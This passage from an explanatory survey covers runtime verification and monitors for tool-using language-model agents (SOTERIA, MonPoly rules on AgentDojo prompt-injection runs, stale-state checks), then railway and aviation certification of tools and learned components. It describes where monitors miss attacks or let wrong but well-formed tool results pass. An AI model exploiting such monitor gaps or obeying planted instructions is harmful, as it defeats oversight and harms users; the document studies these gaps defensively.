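SOTERIA's guarantee covers only the rules people give it. A language model drafted the 98 formulas for the three sets of tasks, and the researchers compared them with the written policies clause by clause, which took a few hours per set. They still found wrong and missing formulas later, while auditing the results. The accuracy of the translation from policies into formulas therefore limits the whole system, as it does for domain models.

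The guarantee also depends on the tools. Each tool has a contract that states the conditions its inputs must meet and the conditions its results should then meet. The monitor compares each result with the contract and stops the run if they disagree, but a wrong answer in the right format passes. For example, if the No-Flown tool reads an outdated database and wrongly returns "true", both Dafny and the monitor will accept the cancellation. When a tool that changes something breaks its contract, the monitor detects the violation only after the change.

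Dafny can't handle plans with loops in SOTERIA's encoding, and it sometimes fails to verify a plan within the allowed number of attempts. The agent then continues with a partly verified plan, and the monitor alone has to prevent violations.

### What looking ahead adds

A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce a requirement to act later. In the file tasks, for example, the agent must read back each file it writes to check the result. Writing the file doesn't break this rule. The agent breaks it by stopping without reading the file back, and by then there is no call left to block. Dafny can reject a plan if any successful path through it omits the read.

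Looking ahead also helps with dead ends. SOTERIA checks that a plan always has a possible next step until it succeeds or reaches a designated stopping point. This resembles the calculation that removed the gully from the rover's safe set. But someone has to specify which stopping points are acceptable. A plan that cancels a flight and stops before the refund could pass the check unless a rule requires every cancellation to end with a refund.

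The plan also gives the agent a way to continue after a block. SOTERIA shows the model the remaining steps and removes branches as tool results rule them out. In SOTERIA's normal mode, the model can also make harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation if the customer asks. A stricter mode allows only the steps in the plan, which is safer if the rules are incomplete but makes the agent less flexible.

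### False alarms

A monitor that blocks too much makes an agent useless, and small error rates add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a task with 50 actions has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms by applying rules to recorded runs. It defines five general rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One lets an agent delete something only if someone approved the deletion earlier. Others require similar approval for payments and for sending data to outsiders. MonPoly, an existing monitor, can check such rules.

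On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent, the rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, about one alarm in 400 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

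The alarm rate is this high partly because users in AgentDojo can't approve actions. Each user sends one message at the start, so the payment rule flags every payment. In τ-bench, the benchmark that Sah and colleagues used, users can reply to the agent, and 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything. The same rules might raise far fewer alarms there, but the recordings contain no labeled attacks, so we can't use them to measure how many real attacks the rules would catch.

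More specific rules worked better. For banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the recipient doesn't appear in earlier account records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell clearly in a larger set of recordings from other models.

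In 52% of the successful attacks, a general rule raised its first alarm before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 18%, the first alarm came at that call, which is early enough if the monitor checks calls before they run. The remaining 30% triggered no alarm. Because the study only replayed recordings, it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a block.

### When the situation changes after the check

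*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of checking an action at the moment a change is written to a database. In one example, an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. While the agent is still planning, either someone adds an audit note to the record or a new validation fails. Only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.

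The simplest check compares version numbers and blocks the action if the record has changed at all. In 1,600 scripted tests with harmless changes, this blocked 80% of the actions. A check that reexamined the actual conditions, such as whether the snapshot was still valid, blocked none of them. Both checks prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. However, the version check was reliable only if the harness stored the version number itself. When the harness used the number the language model wrote in its request, some unsafe writes got through because the model had copied the number incorrectly.

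Checking the actual conditions works only for conditions that somebody has listed. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't on the list, the check missed all five. A version check would also block many harmless actions, but it can catch a hazard that nobody thought of if the hazard changes the record that the check compares.

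## How safety standards treat solvers, tools and learned components

Before a train carries passengers in Europe, its developers have to convince an independent assessor that it is safe. Aircraft developers have to convince a government agency such as the FAA. Neither the assessor nor the agency can repeat all the developers' work, so both rely on standards that specify in advance what evidence is enough.

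For rail, the evidence required depends on a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Reichl's *Using Formal Methods for Verification and Validation in Railway* gives the tolerable hazard rate at SIL 4 as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function. Testing can't establish rates that low, so the European software standard EN 50128 lists methods for each level instead. It "highly recommends" formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, both for the software and for data such as Siemens's track tables. Developers may use another method but have to give their reasons, as *CENELEC EN 50128*, by the tool company AdaCore, explains.

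### Tools that check and tools that generate

Most of these methods depend on software tools, which can contain bugs too. EN 50128 sorts tools into three classes by what a bug could do:

| Class | What a bug in the tool could do | Examples | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Affect neither the verification nor the final program | Text editors | The tool's name and version |
| T2 | Hide an error that someone else made | Test managers, code analyzers | Also a reason for choosing it, a manual and control over new versions |
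| T3 | Put a new error into the final program | Compilers, code generators | Also evidence that its output is correct, or that something else catches its errors |

A T2 tool needs less evidence than a code generator because its mistakes cause harm only when there is already an error for it to miss. Suppose one track table in 100 contains a dangerous error, and a T2 checker misses one such error in 100. Then one table in 10,000 reaches the train with an undetected error. A code generator that corrupts one program in 100 does so even when its input is correct.

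ProB, the program that Siemens uses to check track data, is a T2 tool because it can miss an error in the data but can't introduce one. ProB's website lists a T2 certificate at SIL 4 for use at Thales, and railML.org's page *ProB* lists T2 certification for several data-validation applications. These certificates cover particular uses and don't establish that ProB gives the right answer for every formula.

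To depend less on ProB, some railway projects check the same properties with a second, separately written program and investigate any disagreement. The same idea works for T3 tools. Leuschel and colleagues mention that Siemens uses two code generators and checks redundant data while the train is running, which can expose a bug that affects only one generator. But comparing two checkers won't reveal a mistake in a rule given to both, because both will apply it correctly and agree.

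CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, has replaced EN 50128 at the European level, and national editions of the old standard are being phased out. Slovakia's standards office, for example, set October 30, 2026 as the date for withdrawing its edition. The new standard keeps the three tool classes. QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716* quotes its requirement that developers justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

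The lighter requirements for checkers make sense when competent engineers produce what is being checked. If a language model wrote the tables and half of them were wrong, one table in 200 would be wrong and still pass the checker in the example, instead of one in 10,000. A checker used this way should probably have to meet requirements closer to those for T3.

### From requirements to code

Aviation regulators normally accept software developed according to DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety.

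The standard's central idea is tracing. If it applied to the imaginary rover, the developers would start from the requirement that the rover never drives with its arm out. They would refine this into requirements detailed enough to program from, such as "send the drive command only if the arm sensor reads 'stowed' and the battery is sufficiently charged". Each detailed requirement leads to particular lines of code:

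```
if arm_stowed and battery_ok:
    send(drive)
```

Reviewers follow these links from requirements to code, looking for requirements that nobody implemented, and from code back to requirements, looking for code with no corresponding requirement.

Structural coverage tests these links. Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the code were used. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes three tests for the rover:

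| Arm stowed | Battery charged | Drive command |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | sent |
| no | yes | not sent |
| yes | no | not sent |

The first two rows differ only in the arm, and the first and third differ only in the battery. A decision with ten independent conditions needs about 11 tests of this kind, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

### Qualified tools and accepted proofs

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the evidence for five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For level A software, a code generator needs TQL-1 and an ordinary checker needs TQL-5.

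DO-178C has a category between these two that EN 50128 lacks. It covers verification tools whose results developers use to justify skipping work other than the check the tool performs. For example, if developers use an analyzer to prove that a program never divides by zero, and rely on that proof to drop some of the tests for unusual inputs, the analyzer needs TQL-4 at level A. A checker that lets a company stop reviewing code written by a language model could belong in this category too.

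Under the rule about verified output, nobody has to qualify a SAT solver if a small qualified program checks each of the solver's certificates.

Another companion standard, DO-333, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound. This would be hard to do for today's neural-network verifiers, several of which have reported false results. If a proof replaces tests, developers have no test runs in which to measure coverage, so they must instead show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that no requirements are missing, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code usually assumes that the processor works correctly.

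### An experiment with an off switch

NASA accepted the Remote Agent on a different basis, despite its known bugs. It flew as a brief experiment, lasting a few days, on an uncrewed probe, and operators could switch it off with one command and return control to the ordinary flight software.

An off switch can limit the damage from a failure, but it doesn't make the failure less likely. It works only if people notice the problem in time and something reliable can take over. There are only seconds to do this when an aircraft is about to collide. If an agent sends email, switching it off prevents further messages but doesn't undo the ones already sent.

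*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on proposed European guidance, describes a more cautious kind of experiment in aviation. In "shadow operations", a system runs in real conditions to gather experience. If nobody acts on its output, its mistakes do no harm. But such a trial doesn't show how pilots would respond to the system's advice or what situations that advice would lead to.

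### The network as an untrusted generator

These standards focus mainly on errors that nothing else would catch. European regulators have begun to apply the same principle to learned components. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) writes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification at a level that depends on the risk.

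For example, to accept the proofs Claude wrote for 123 software libraries, an assessor would examine the theorem prover and the statements it checked, not Claude.

Few agents have all their output verified in this way. A monitor can enforce a refund limit, but developers still need evidence that the network refunds the right customers. A second call to the same model doesn't count as independent verification, and a human reviewer isn't necessarily a full check either. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare their options. Its maker stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but a pilot in a hurry may accept the system's top option without evaluating it, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

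A checker that runs in flight is part of the aircraft's software, so it must meet DO-178C itself rather than be qualified as a tool under DO-330. Using one can still reduce what developers must show about the network. Under ARP4754, the standard for whole aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can sometimes combine a level A part with an independent part at level C. A simple monitor could be the level A part and the network the level C part, if a catastrophe requires both to fail. This doesn't work if the aircraft can't fly without the network, because blocking the network would then be catastrophic.

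### DO-178C without readable code

A network that acts unchecked needs evidence about itself, and here much of DO-178C stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the underlying difference: machine learning infers functions from data, whereas conventional engineers write them from requirements. The consequences vary by objective:

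| Objective | What it shows for ordinary code | What it shows for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trace code to requirements | Every line has a purpose | Nothing, because no requirement belongs to a particular weight |
| Review code against detailed requirements | The logic is right | Nothing, because there are no detailed requirements to compare the weights with |
| Structural coverage | Tests have used all the code | Almost nothing, because a single input can use all of it |
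| Test against high-level requirements | Behavior is right in the tested cases | The same, but with less reason to expect it between them |
| Test on the real computer | The program works on that hardware | The same |

Code coverage is misleading for neural networks because tests can reach full coverage without showing that the network behaves safely. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network can be a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. One input that produces both a positive and a negative sum runs every line and takes both branches, which meets the coverage requirement even for level A, but an input that leads to a collision runs the same lines.

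EN 50128 requires developers to verify data as thoroughly as the software that uses it, so classifying a learned component's weights as data instead of code doesn't reduce the verification required. Engineers can check that a track's slope is below 5%, but they don't know what value a particular weight should have.

The replacements under discussion focus on the training data and the conditions of use. According to mefby, under EASA's proposed guidance, developers would describe precisely the conditions the system can handle and show that the data represents them. The description serves as a "proxy" for tracing, because developers show that the network was operating within the declared conditions instead of explaining why it gave a certain output. This proxy is considerably weaker than tracing, because a network can fail in conditions that its training data covered well, as the ACAS Xu collisions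 show.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Aviation's main attempt at a standard for learned components is a joint project of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the draft. The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only if training ends before use. It also goes no higher than level C, so it would exclude a collision-avoidance network that had to meet level B, as TCAS software generally does.

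The first ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Most language-model agents are trained with reinforcement learning, so the first edition won't cover them, even for minor functions.

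EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning, while reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI, which includes language models, will be addressed later. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA has applied its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that the existing rules don't fit.

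In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. According to mefby, it also covers language models, and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their function may be. The proposal isn't binding, and comments closed only in August.

Symbolic planners may also face new requirements. The paper distinguishes a traditional program, whose rules people wrote directly into the code, from a reasoning engine, which draws conclusions from a body of knowledge. A planner with a domain model seems to be a reasoning engine, so its developers would have to show that the domain model is correct and complete. This requirement is reasonable because no proof about the planner can show that.

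The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a plan rather than detailed requirements, and favors starting with low-risk applications. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The distinction matters because those changes would gradually invalidate the evidence collected before approval.

Rail has gone less far than aviation, as its general software standard, EN 50716, has no process for learned components comparable to the one in ED-324. The old EN 50128 mentioned artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults during operation, and advised against it for safety-related software. The EU's AI Act requires lawmakers to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account in future rail rules, as it does for aviation. For now, a developer who wants a neural network to recognize signals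 has the best chance of approval if conventional software checks the result. The check has to be good, because a poor one can make the train less safe, as the image check in the simulated railway yard did.

### Does certification measure safety?

A common objection is that these standards measure how carefully people worked more than how safe the product is. Developers can trace every requirement and test every branch of a program that does the wrong thing. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The software did what its requirements specified, but there were mistakes in those requirements and in the assumptions about how pilots would react.

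Defenders of the standards reply that nobody can test the most critical software for long enough to measure its safety directly, so some of the evidence has to come from how developers built it. Tracing and coverage also find real mistakes, even if nobody knows how much they reduce the failure rate. This defense is good for conventional software, which has been in service for decades, but much weaker for the proposed rules on training data, because there is almost no experience to show that a network developed this way is safe.

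Direct measurement is more practical for less critical functions. Aviation guidance typically allows a failure with major effects about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a function meets this limit takes 300,000 hours without such a failure. A thousand simulators could complete those hours in under two weeks, though the simulated flights would have to resemble real ones. That amount of testing is feasible, which is a good reason for ED-324 to stop at level C, whether or not its drafters made this calculation.

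According to mefby, EASA's draft guidance could also lower the required assurance level by one for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. A warning system that prevents many accidents might then reach aircraft sooner, despite weaker evidence about its own failures. The benefit is hard to prove before the system is in use, because accidents are so rare that even a very good system may prevent none during a trial.
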